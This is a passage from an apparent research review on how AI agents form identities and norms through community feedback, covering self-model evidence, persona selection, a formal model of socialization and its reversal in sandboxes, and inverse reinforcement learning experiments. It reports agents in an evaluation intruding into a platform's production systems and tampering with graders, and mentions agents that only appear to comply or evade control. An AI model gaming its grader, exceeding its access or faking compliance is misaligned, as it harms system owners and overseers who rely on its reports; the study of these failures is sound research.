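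To represent social influence, Sama and colleagues gave each option a bonus proportional to the share of an agent's neighbours who chose it. Larger bonuses made the population more uniform, and this happened faster when the agents started out close to frugalism or individualism. They conclude that repeated social reinforcement can become part of an agent's identity, which is a stronger claim than their equations support. The bonus affects which vehicle an agent takes, but the rule that moves values closer to the agent or further away counts only cost, time, crowding and carbon, so neighbours can change an agent's identity only by getting it to take different trips. The agents also identified with four values and not with one another, and no experiment removed the neighbours to see whether the change lasted.

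### The Self-Emergence Agent Architecture

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (Liu, September 2026) draws directly on the looking-glass self. It proposes a society of identical language-model agents that come to differ by comparing themselves with one another. Each agent has a table of probabilities for moving between four states: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. After acting, the agent writes a reflection, which the software turns into changes to the table. Most earlier systems of this kind stored agents' reflections as text, and Liu argues that such an agent can summarize a lesson without changing its disposition.

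Liu has built a simpler version without a language model. Five agents start out identical. Each has an "experience need", a set of three numbers that drifts at random and stands for its path through life. When an agent is in some state, the program compares that state's typical behaviour with the agent's current need:

*r* = similarity − 0.80 + noise

A positive *r* makes the agent more likely to enter that state again, and a negative *r* makes it less likely. Because the agents' needs diverge, different states become the most likely in different agents. In 30 runs of 600 steps, the average distance between the agents' probability tables rose from 0.03 to 1.91. It stayed at 0 for control agents, which computed *r* but never applied it.

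The program also keeps a running average of each agent's behaviour and another of the group's. The gap between the two reached 0.35, against 0.08 for the controls, and Liu interprets this as each agent increasingly distinguishing itself from the group. But neither average appears in the rule that changes the agent, so an agent running alone would develop in the same way. The prototype shows that feedback can turn random differences in experience into stable differences in disposition, but it doesn't test whether comparison with others shapes a self.

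Liu ran a second experiment to test whether these dispositions could change again. After 300 steps, Liu reversed the feedback for each agent's favourite state, so that being in that state always counted against it. All 150 agents moved to a new favourite, with a median delay of 152 steps. Their community stayed the same throughout, so they were responding to a change in circumstances.

Liu then interviewed the agents using DeepSeek-Chat, a commercial language model. The prompt contained an agent's dominant state, its trait scores, the group's averages and the differences between them, along with an instruction not to contradict this profile. The impulsive agent reported that it was 0.55 above the group on risk-taking. Across ten runs, the agents' answers overlapped less than those of the controls (0.27 against 0.39). This shows that a language model can describe a table of numbers in the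 first person. One control agent said its lack of change was consistent with "the control condition", which was named in the prompt.

Agents discussed whether to leave a shelter that was running out of supplies, with prompts that gave each one a disposition and told it to stay in character. Afterwards each agent named the peer it agreed with least. Over six runs, the least popular agent received an average of 77% of the possible votes, compared with 33% in the control groups. In the run whose transcript Liu published, all five agents chose the impulsive agent, including the impulsive agent itself. Three of the others named themselves as the peer they agreed with most. These votes for themselves are poor evidence that the agents could tell themselves from others.

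The full architecture remains a proposal. In the planned experiments, language-model agents would converse for at least 500 steps, edit their own tables through written reflections, and give an interview every 50 steps. Liu would put the same questions to isolated agents to test whether society matters. Liu says the main technical risk is turning written reflections into changes to the table.

### What counts as a self-model in a language model

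A language model's self-model might be in its weights or in text that software loads into its context. Researchers usually look for it in the model's descriptions of itself, its predictions of its own behavior, and any stored notes or persona file.

A model's statements about itself are the easiest evidence to collect, but fluent self-description is weak evidence because a model can produce it without any information about its own conduct. It can take the words from human writing and end up describing a human being. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, promised a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

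A model can also repeat what its developer wrote. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, confirmed that the document was part of the model's training. If Claude says that it cares about honesty, it may be reciting what it was trained on. The statement could still be true, since the same training may have made the model honest, but a researcher would have to check how the model behaves. Liu's interviews show that a model's statements about itself may also come from its prompt.

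A model's predictions of its own behaviour are better evidence because a researcher can compare them with what the model later does. Models predicted poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, although training experiments suggest that models can sometimes describe habits they have acquired. Stored notes and persona files fit the definition of a self-model most literally. A researcher can read them, edit a line and see whether the agent behaves differently. A note such as "the regulars think I am too slow to get to the point" records an imagined judgement, as Cooley's account requires. But an operator or a user may have written the note, and if the agent's behaviour reverts when the note is deleted, the agent has not internalized anything.

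### Identity set by the developer

A community may matter much less than Cooley and Mead suggest if the developer has already settled what the agent is. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training future versions "to become the kind of entity the constitution describes". According to The Decoder, it also states that Claude should see itself as neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human, and should explore its own existence with curiosity.

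Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because training a model on one narrow behaviour can change its understanding of who it is. If Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their emotions, even when this didn't help, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

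According to the persona selection model described by Marks and colleagues, training selects a character from the many that a model can simulate. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. For example, training a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can lead it to express a desire to harm people, because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same training does not have this broad effect if the requests ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

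On this account, a forum's votes could affect more than an assistant's tone. If a developer trains the assistant on upvoted replies that mock beginners, it may become more like a person who enjoys mocking beginners. But if each poster had asked for a "roast" of their code, the same replies would fit a good-natured assistant following instructions. So a developer who uses a community's feedback also has to consider what each reply implies about the character who wrote it.

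Developers are arguably the main influence, because they control the weights and can retrain the model if they don't like the result. But according to Marks and colleagues, they start from characters in human writing, and Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. The principles also have social sources. Fortune (2026) notes that the company's 2023 constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document that describes its character.

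### The role-play view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. They used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person keeps one object in mind while answering, but a language model may not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. The model's statements about itself may work the same way. Several characters could fit the conversation so far, and "I" refers to whichever one the model happens to continue.

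Marks and colleagues count this paper among the precursors of their account. Their account differs from a pure role-play view mainly in how much they expect training to determine which character appears. They leave open whether the underlying model has goals separate from the character's or is more like a simulation engine with no goals.

The view explains the blazer and the MacBook Pro well. It has more trouble explaining Hao and Ho's finding that changing what "I" refers to changes a model's choices, unless one adds that a character's choices depend on what the model takes the character to be. But then it is hard to say how playing a character all the time differs from having that character. Mead would not have treated the two as opposites. He regretted the phrase "taking the role of the other" because it suggests an actor's attitude, which is more sophisticated than what he meant.

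### What happens when the community changes

These theories imply different predictions about what would happen to an AI agent that moved from one community to another, though none was developed to make them.

| Account | In a new community | Without any community |
|---|---|---|
| Cooley | The agent's idea of itself shifts once it can imagine the new members' opinions | The old idea lasts while the agent imagines someone judging it |
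| Mead | Another self forms for the new group and may conflict with the old one | The agent goes on judging itself by the old group's standards |
| Sama and colleagues | Choices follow the new neighbours immediately; identity follows if the new choices serve different values | The pressure to conform ends; identity stays until experience changes it |
| Developer-set identity | Tone may adapt, but values and self-description stay | The agent behaves much as it did before it joined |
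| Role play | The model plays whichever character fits the new conversation | The character reverts to whatever the remaining context suggests |

An experimenter could put one copy of an assistant in the blunt forum and an identical copy in a support group for nervous beginners. After six months, she would remove the threads, notes and instructions, then ask both copies to criticize the same code and describe themselves. If they still differed, the developer's design could not be the whole explanation, and Mead's account would look more plausible. If they behaved alike, she could move each copy into the other's community. A rapid change would favour role play, while little change would favour an identity set by the developer.

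This test works only if life in the community changes the assistant's weights. Otherwise, removing the notes and threads removes everything it learned, and the two copies will match each other no matter which theory is right about agents that do keep learning. For the same reason, persona drift among agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would not show that the agents had acquired new selves if the drift came only from their context. The role-play view is also hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any lasting change by saying that training has altered which characters the model tends to play.

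## A formal model of socialization and its reversal

If an assistant moved from one forum to another, its conduct would depend on how quickly experience in the new community outweighed experience in the old one. In *Alignment by Socialization*, a preprint dated 20 November 2026, Brennan, Lo and Zhao model this process for a very simple agent that keeps a tally of what people have rewarded and acts accordingly. Their model makes it possible to calculate how much contrary experience would undo what the agent learned.

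### Copies that share one fate

The agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, when someone asks an assistant to share a document, it can complete the task by sending the document or follow the rule by withholding it. Each combination of how urgent the request is, how sensitive the document is, and whether the recipient is authorized counts as a separate situation.

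Many copies of the agent run at once, and together with their successors they form a lineage. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation and each picks an action. A state shared by all copies then determines whether the task or the conduct earns the reward. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces *m* copies for the next generation, and the rest produce none. "Reproduction" stands for ordinary decisions, such as a training procedure carrying successful runs forward, a customer giving the next job to the instance that finished the last one, or a platform cutting off an instance that breaks a rule.

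Suppose the task earns the reward in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time conduct earns the reward, which takes five generations on average. If 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, a given copy succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but no other split makes the lineage grow faster in the long run.

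Suppose *m* is 2 and, over ten generations, the task earns the reward eight times and conduct twice. The 80/20 lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each task generation and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each conduct generation, so it finishes at 6.9 times its original size. A 90/10 lineage finishes at 4.4 times its original size, a 50/50 lineage stays the same size, and the lineage that always chooses the task dies out.

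The split protects the lineage just as spreading money across investments protects an investor. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses the same reasoning to explain several odd behaviours seen in organisms from ants to people. One is probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is rewarded.

### Growth regret

Let *p* be the frequency with which people reward the task in some situation, and *f* the share of copies that choose it. The lineage's average growth, measured in logarithms, is

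ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. Growth regret is the amount by which any other split falls short:

R = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the 90/10 lineage it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per generation. After 100 generations, the 90/10 lineage is only about 1% as large as the 80/20 one. If every copy always chooses the task, the regret is infinite.

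The formula also covers absolute rules. If people never reward sharing a certain document, *p* is 0 and the best share is also 0. So an agent could learn from these frequencies alone to follow a strict rule in one situation and to compromise in another.

The model represents the community only as *p*, which records how often people reward each action in each situation. It leaves out who the people are, why they approve, and whether they influence one another. Unlike agents with an internal social reward, the agent doesn't want approval; selection or learning adjusts what it does. The model is therefore much more useful for studying whether a change lasts than for studying whose norms the agent adopts.

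### Three ways to settle the conflict

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies. The simplest always chooses the task. It is the best possible policy in what they call a sandbox, where an automated scorer checks only task completion. But it causes the lineage to end when the agent is among people who sometimes reward conduct.

Brennan and colleagues' motivating case is an evaluation that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026. It gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks and scored them on whether they captured a "flag" from a target program. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended route to the flag was closed. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grader. A sandbox that rewards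 only the flag would favour such conduct. But some agents refused or held back, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that these observations don't establish why the agents behaved as they did.

A fixed linear policy weighs the two objectives against each other:

P(task) = σ(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C)

Here u_T is how much is at stake in the task, u_C is how much is at stake in the rule, and the designer sets the weights θ_T and θ_C in advance. The function σ again converts a number into a probability. If the task stakes are high enough, the agent will usually choose the task over the rule, however much is at stake in the rule. In a simulated world of 144 situations, the best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. At conduct stakes of 2.5, where people never reward the task, an agent with these weights chooses the task about 29% of the time when the task stakes are 3, and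 over 99% of the time when they are 6. The designer could set the task weight to zero, but then the agent chooses the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

The learned policy starts out unsure about *p*. It represents this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which gives each possible frequency a weight proportional to

*p*^(α−1) · (1 − *p*)^(β−1)

If α and β are both 1, all frequencies are equally plausible. Suppose the agent then meets the situation *n* times and people reward the task on *k* of them. Each task reward multiplies the weight by *p*, and each conduct reward multiplies it by 1 − *p*. The result is another Beta distribution, with α + *k* in place of α and β + *n* − *k* in place of β. Its average is

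*f* = (α + *k*) / (α + β + *n*)

The agent chooses the task with this probability, which maximizes its expected growth given what it has seen. With α and β at 1, an agent with no experience chooses the task half the time. After ten exposures with eight task rewards, it does so 75% of the time, and after 139 exposures with no task rewards, 0.7% of the time. Because the formula doesn't include the stakes, only a change in what people reward can change this probability, and making a request more urgent has no effect.

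After 20,000 generations, or about 139 exposures to each of the 144 simulated situations, the learned policy's regret averaged 0.005 nats, against 0.074 for the best fixed linear policy. It overtook the linear policy after about nine exposures per situation. In one simulated run, though, it still broke the rule more often than the linear policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never rewarded the task. It also fails to generalize, sharing a new kind of confidential document half the time, however closely the document resembles ones it has learned to withhold. An agent that pooled experience from similar situations would do better, but the model doesn't explain how it would learn which situations are similar.

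Selection can produce the same formula without any learning. If a population has many lineages, each with a fixed split, and those splits initially follow a Beta distribution, the population's average split changes exactly as the learned policy does. A developer who keeps only the well-liked versions of an assistant could therefore end up with versions that match users' judgements. It would be misleading to call those versions socialized, because none of them changed.

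### How long socialization lasts

Suppose an agent has met one situation 139 times among people who never rewarded the task. A developer then moves it to a sandbox that always rewards the task. After *n* exposures there, the agent chooses the task with probability

(1 + *n*) / (141 + *n*)

This reaches one half when *n* is 139, so reversing the agent's usual behaviour takes as many contrary exposures as it took to form it. Violations begin much sooner. If an evaluator checks one copy's decision at each exposure, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* checks is the product of *n* fractions: 140/141, 140/142, 140/143 and so on. This chance falls below one half at the fourteenth check. Over 90% of the copies still observe the rule at that point, so an evaluator who looked only at typical behaviour would think that little had changed.

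More experience among people delays reversal more than it delays the first violation. When Brennan and colleagues raised the number of conduct observations from 10 to 1,000, the reversal point rose from 10 exposures to 1,000, but the median first violation rose only from 4 to 37. In general, the time to reversal grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the time to a first violation grows with the square root of that number.

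Large deployments make this worse. If each copy has a 0.7% chance of breaking the rule and an evaluator checks 100 copies acting at once, there is a 51% chance that at least one breaks it at the first sandbox exposure, before any contrary reward has had an effect.

These results assume that the agent never forgets. Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the latest state rewarded. A sandbox reverses this agent's behaviour within seven exposures, however long it spent among people. Because it adapts quickly, it is better at following a community whose opinions change, but it is also easy to corrupt. An agent that never forgets is slow to unlearn what it was rewarded for early on. If it starts with 14 exposures in a sandbox, it still breaks the rule about 10% of the time after 139 exposures among people who never reward the task.

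If people merely stop rewarding the agent, its counts and conduct stay the same. Internalization in this sense follows from the assumption that the agent keeps its counts, so the model is not evidence that a real agent would internalize anything. The model also cannot represent an agent that behaves differently when it thinks no one is watching.

### Experiments with small neural networks

Brennan and colleagues tested whether small neural networks behave in similar ways, because a real agent does not keep a tally for each situation. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, took the task stakes and conduct stakes as inputs, and produced a probability of choosing the task. The networks spent 20,000 generations in the simulated human environment, then 3,000 in a sandbox (about 21 exposures per situation).

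Five of the eight learners were networks, and the other three were simpler. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward. Others were trained to seek reward, which made them more likely to repeat their own rewarded actions. The networks also differed in how much of their history they kept training on. A network with full replay trained on samples from all of it, while one with no replay trained only on the newest observation.

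| Learner | Trains on | Violation rate in the sandbox | Violation rate at twice the highest task stakes met in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy (counts) | Whole history | 13% after 21 exposures | 50% |
| Averaging rule (pools similar situations) | Whole history | 16% after 21 exposures | 12% |
| Linear policy with learned weights | Newest observation | Over 97% after 3.5 exposures | 99.9% |
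| Predicting network | Newest observation | Over 99% after 3.5 exposures | 8% |
| Predicting network with an input marking where people never reward the task | Newest observation | Over 99% after 3.5 exposures | 43% |
| Predicting network | Whole history | 12% after 21 exposures | 9% |
| Reward-seeking network | Newest observation | 100% after 10 exposures | 83% |
| Reward-seeking network | Whole history | At most 0.01% after 21 exposures | 69% |

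The sandbox figures are averages over the 60 situations in which people had never rewarded the task. The last column shows behaviour in a situation of the same kind, after the human phase and before the sandbox.

Only the predicting network with full replay came close to matching people's judgements across all the situations. Its regret was 0.0011 nats, compared with 0.0048 for the counting rule. It also followed the predicted pattern over time. After 14, 139 and 1,389 exposures among people, it first violated the norm after about 6, 16 and 48 sandbox exposures, and its behaviour reversed after 15, 129 and 1,197. Without replay, the predicting network reversed after a single exposure per situation at every depth.

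The reward-seeking network with full replay resisted the sandbox best, so prediction isn't better in every respect. But where people disagreed, this network always sided with the majority, so its regret reached 1.1 nats and was still rising. It also became much more likely to break the rule at stakes it hadn't encountered before. A developer who cares only about a few strict rules in familiar situations might still prefer it.

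"Full replay" also means that the network continued to train on the community's old judgements throughout the sandbox phase, even though the community was no longer present. The networks without replay therefore better test whether a change stored in the weights can survive on its own, and in those networks the change disappeared almost at once. Slower learning barely helped, since the predicting networks without replay all exceeded a 99% violation rate within five exposures per situation across learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. A developer could imitate replay by mixing earlier human feedback into later training on tasks, but this would preserve the old conduct by renewing the pressure that produced it.

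### When a built-in prohibition is better

When an agent learns a rule by counting, its violation rate falls towards zero but never reaches it, so the expected number of violations keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. A prohibition removes the action altogether, which prevents later training from corrupting the rule but also prevents evidence from correcting it.

Brennan and colleagues treat a prohibition as an extreme prior belief, with β set to infinity. Setting β to 10,000 gives the agent the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favour of conduct before it has met anyone. A designer could instead make the agent 99% certain that people never reward the task, and let it learn normally once a task reward proves this wrong. The table compares these designs over 139 exposures, both when the designer is right (people never reward the task in this situation) and when the designer is wrong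 (they reward it 5% of the time).

| Design | Expected violations per copy, if the designer is right | Chance that 100 copies commit no violation, if right | Chance that a deployment of 100 copies survives, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior leaning (α = β = 1) | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99% certain | 0.010 | 37% | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

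The last column assumes that the deployment ends if people reward the task and none of the 100 copies has chosen it. This penalizes excessive caution harshly, and a company that lost only some customers by refusing the task would do better than these figures show.

A prohibition is clearly better when the designer is sure that people never reward the action, especially if a single violation can end the whole deployment, for example because a regulator halts it. When the designer is unsure and a violation affects only the copy that committed it, a learned rule with a strong prior is usually better, because the agent can still find out that the rule was wrong. If the designer is unsure and one violation ends everything, no design is safe. Brennan and colleagues also recommend prohibiting actions only in specific situations, since an agent that always refuses is no more viable among people than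 one that never refuses.

This supports the hybrid proposals in which an agent learns within fixed limits, but only if the limits hold. In the formal model, a prohibited action has a probability of exactly zero. Instructing a language model to refuse doesn't guarantee that. The agent also has to recognize when the prohibited situation has arisen, and the formal model assumes that it does.

### How much depends on the assumptions

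The 80/20 result holds only if copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. Biologists who study similar strategies often assume a milder penalty. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020), for example, gives organisms that don't match their environment low but generally non-zero fitness. Brennan and colleagues show that such leniency matters a lot. Suppose copies that break the rule keep a fraction η of the successors they would otherwise have had. The best share for the task is then *p*/(1 − η), up to a maximum of 1. If they keep 10%, the best split moves from 80/20 to about 89/11. If they keep 20%, selection favours breaking the rule every time, even though people still reward conduct in a fifth of generations. A community that regularly disapproves of rule-breaking can therefore have no effect if its sanctions are too weak.

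Leniency towards refusal has the opposite effect. If copies that decline a rewarded task keep half their successors, always observing the rule is best whenever people reward the task no more than half the time. An agent that estimated *p* and acted accordingly would commit no violations during its first 139 sandbox exposures, whereas the original learned policy has a median first violation at exposure 14. The early violations therefore result from all-or-nothing selection and the matching it favours, and needn't occur in every agent that learns from people.

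The assumption that all copies face the same state is just as important. Suppose each copy of the forum assistant serves a different member, and 80% of members like blunt replies. Each member judges only their own copy, so the copies never all receive bad verdicts at once. The lineage then grows fastest if every copy is blunt, which leaves no copy giving the replies the minority prefers. Matching is best only when one verdict applies to all the copies, as when a platform changes its policy. If the verdict is shared half the time, the lineage grows fastest when 88% of copies take the more popular action, and if it is shared a tenth of the time, 97%. Real communities make both kinds of judgement, in proportions that are hard to estimate.

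The model also assumes that the rewards reflect sound judgement, or at least that earning them counts as success. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed or manipulated environment would socialize an agent just as effectively as a good one. If a community rewarded cruelty to beginners, an assistant could learn to be cruel and have zero regret as the model measures it. Because the agent can't influence the state, the model leaves out agents that tamper with their graders, as many did in the OpenAI evaluation that motivated the model.

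Two companion papers consider judges who make mistakes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When the agents evaluate those variants against the wrong target, a wider search only brings them to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance improves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that very strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour agents that only appear to comply, or that evade control. Behaviour established through control may also erode once the restrictions end. Telling good agents from bad ones takes effort but benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. All three papers build on the same growth model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

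### A proposed test on a language model

Nobody has tested these predictions on a language model. The networks in the experiments had two or three inputs and chose between two actions. They could not ask for clarification or defer to a person. A language model brings knowledge from pretraining to every situation, and its developers usually train it to raise a reward score, which does not in general make it match people's divided judgements. Its socialization might last longer than a small network's or disappear just as fast.

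Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on a model with open weights. They would give it tasks that each pair a goal with a rule of conduct, and vary the importance of the goal and the rule independently. In one phase, human evaluations would determine which action earned the reward. In the other, a sandbox would reward completing the task whether or not the model followed the rule. Some versions of the model would start with the human phase and others with the sandbox phase, and the length of the phases would vary. As with the small networks, some versions would learn to predict the rewarded action and others would learn from their own rewards, with or without replay of the full history.

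The researchers would then raise the value of the task beyond anything in training, with the rule held fixed, to see whether the model breaks the rule when the task is valuable enough. They would count the sandbox exposures before the first violation and before the model's usual behaviour reversed, and compare the results with the square-root and proportional patterns. In the versions exposed to the sandbox first, they would measure how much human feedback it took to undo the earlier training. They also want to know whether a penalty for drifting away from the socialized model slows its corruption, and whether violations ever become rare enough for the rule to resemble a prohibition, though no finite number of trials could show that the probability of a violation was exactly zero.

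The design could separate the effect of human feedback from that of memory, but it would not by itself show that a community had shaped the model. To show that, the researchers would need evaluators who respond to one another's judgements and an identical copy of the model trained by a group with different norms.

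## Experiments in which agents learn from human groups and social reward

The agent in Brennan and colleagues' model learns what people want only when they reward it. An agent that watches people instead has to infer their values from a record of their actions.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that behavior results from planning and infers the rewards the planner was pursuing. Suppose a cook picks up an onion and can either put it in her own pot or hand it to a colleague whose onions are further away. A researcher first chooses features, numbers that describe each moment, such as whether the cook's pot contains an onion and whether the colleague has one. A reward function turns these features into a score, in the simplest case by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. If the cook cares only about her own soup, the weight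 on the colleague's onion is zero.

The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, computes how a cook with those weights would behave, and compares this behaviour with records of real cooks. If real cooks hand over one onion in six and the imagined cook never does, the algorithm raises the weight on the colleague's onion, recomputes the behaviour and compares again. It stops when the imagined cook is in each situation about as often as the real ones are.

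Real people don't make the same choice every time, so many versions of the method assume only that people choose better options more often. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With just two paths, this gives

P(share) = σ(R_share − R_cook)

which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences. If cooks share one onion in six, the reward for cooking must be about 1.6 points higher than the reward for sharing.

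The agent then uses the reward function to plan its own actions. It can therefore find new routes to the same goals in a kitchen with a different floor plan, where an agent that had only memorized the cooks' routes would fail.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with whatever people do. More plausible rewards can also be hard to tell apart. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so she takes the highway.

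A driver who cares only about sustainability also takes the highway, as does anyone whose weight on efficiency is less than about 2.7 times their weight on sustainability. Someone who sees a car on the highway can't tell which of these people is driving. A different choice might distinguish them. If roadworks lowered the highway's efficiency score to −2.3, the first driver would switch to the city route, while the driver who cares only about sustainability would stay on the highway.

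More data of the same kind doesn't always help. The maximum-entropy assumption rules out a reward of zero for everything, because that would predict random choices. But if two features always occur together, the algorithm can put the weight on either one and fit the records equally well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that a reward function learned from people's best conduct may rank the other options wrongly, which matters when the best option isn't available. One remedy is to ask people to compare pairs of paths, including bad ones, instead of only watching what they do.

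### The Overcooked experiment

The University of Washington group that proposed raising agents within a culture tested part of the idea in a version of the video game Overcooked. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected Latino players to share more because earlier research describes US Latinos as more collectivist than White Americans.

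Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. Each soup takes three onions and earns the chef who delivers it 10 points. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left can help by putting an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this leaves less time for making soup. In the first and third of three 60-second rounds, the participant played on the easier left side, and the chef on the right was a bot that called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed. Participants didn't know it was a bot. In Round 2, the participant played on the harder side, and the software randomly assigned them a bot that gave them onions or one that never did.

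In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (about one for every four soups), while White players shared 0.14 (about one for every seven). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (analysis of variance, F = 11.81, P < 0.001).

But the difference is small compared with the spread within each group. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The difference was statistically significant only in Round 1.

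The groups also differed in gender. Women made up 78% of the White players but 52% of the Latino players, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice the effect of culture, though the cultural difference remained significant when they controlled for age, gender and political orientation. The agents, however, learned from the play of everyone in a group, without these controls. By a rough calculation, the different proportions of men could account for a third to a half of the difference in sharing that the agents could learn from.

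The bot's conduct in Round 2, which lasted a minute, had a proportionally larger effect on sharing. Players who received onions shared about twice as many per soup in Round 3 as in Round 1 (F = 26.89), while those who received none hardly changed (F = 0.61). By comparison, the Latino average in Round 1 was about 1.7 times the White average. This part of the study comes closest to socialization, but the learners were human and the experiment ended too soon to show whether the change lasted.

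### What the agents learned from the players

For training data, Oliveira and colleagues cut the Round 1 games into 2,958 short records. Each began when a player picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the shared counter. Of these records, 476 (16%) ended in sharing. The researchers described each moment with 18 numbers, which covered details such as the player's position relative to the stove, the counter and the onions, whether an onion was on the counter, and whether the other player had one.

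A small neural network converted these numbers into a reward. In each round of training, a reinforcement learning algorithm found a policy that did well under the current reward. The program then compared how often this policy and the human players reached each situation, and used the difference to correct the network. The researchers trained one reward function this way on Latino play, one on White play, one only on records that ended in sharing, and one only on records that didn't.

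To compare the results, they calculated a "sharing ratio". For a path τ with *n* steps, the average reward is

A(τ) = (1/*n*) Σ norm(*r*(*t*))

where *r*(*t*) is the learned reward at step *t* and norm rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The sharing ratio is then

SR = A(sharing path) / A(cooking path)

If the average reward per step is 0.3 on a sharing path and 0.6 on a cooking path, the ratio is 0.5. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino play, on White play and on no sharing. The agent trained on no sharing still had a ratio above zero because both paths start at the onions and so have some rewarded features in common.

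The order matches that of the human averages, so the method recovered the direction of the difference. But the ratio measures how a reward function scores two kinds of path, not how often an agent shares. It would also help to know how much the ratio varies between agents trained on randomly chosen groups of players. With so much overlap between individuals, two random groups would differ somewhat too.

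Oliveira and colleagues then tried the same reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino play had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the kitchens where sharing took fewer steps.

Oliveira and colleagues compared the agents with each other in these kitchens, not with people playing the same layouts, so the players' motives remain uncertain. A player may have shared out of general generosity or because the other chef had an unfair disadvantage, and in the original kitchen both motives lead to the same action. If the other chef had the easier side, a generous player might still share while a fair-minded one might stop. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the reward functions may include some concern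 for fairness, but acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions.

### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues accept that copying each group's play would also have produced agents that matched the group averages. They think the main advantage of learning a reward is that agents can apply it to new situations, so they designed a task with no kitchen.

An agent starts with 5 units of money and another, poorer agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, each loses 1 unit to expenses, or 2 units with a probability of 20%. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one receives 2. At each step, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Its income averages about 1.25 units per step and its expenses 1.2, so it can't afford to give much away.

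The researchers reused two of the rewards from the kitchen, replacing "onions in pot" with "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". The first reward was 1 for every agent. The second was 0.27 for the agent trained on Latino play, 0.08 for the one trained on White play, 1 for the fully altruistic agent and 0 for the non-altruistic one. An agent that ran out of money also received a penalty of 1. After training on the task, the agent with Latino rewards donated more often than the one with White rewards, even when the researchers doubled the length of the task or changed the expenses. Both agents donated more when they had plenty and the other agent had little.

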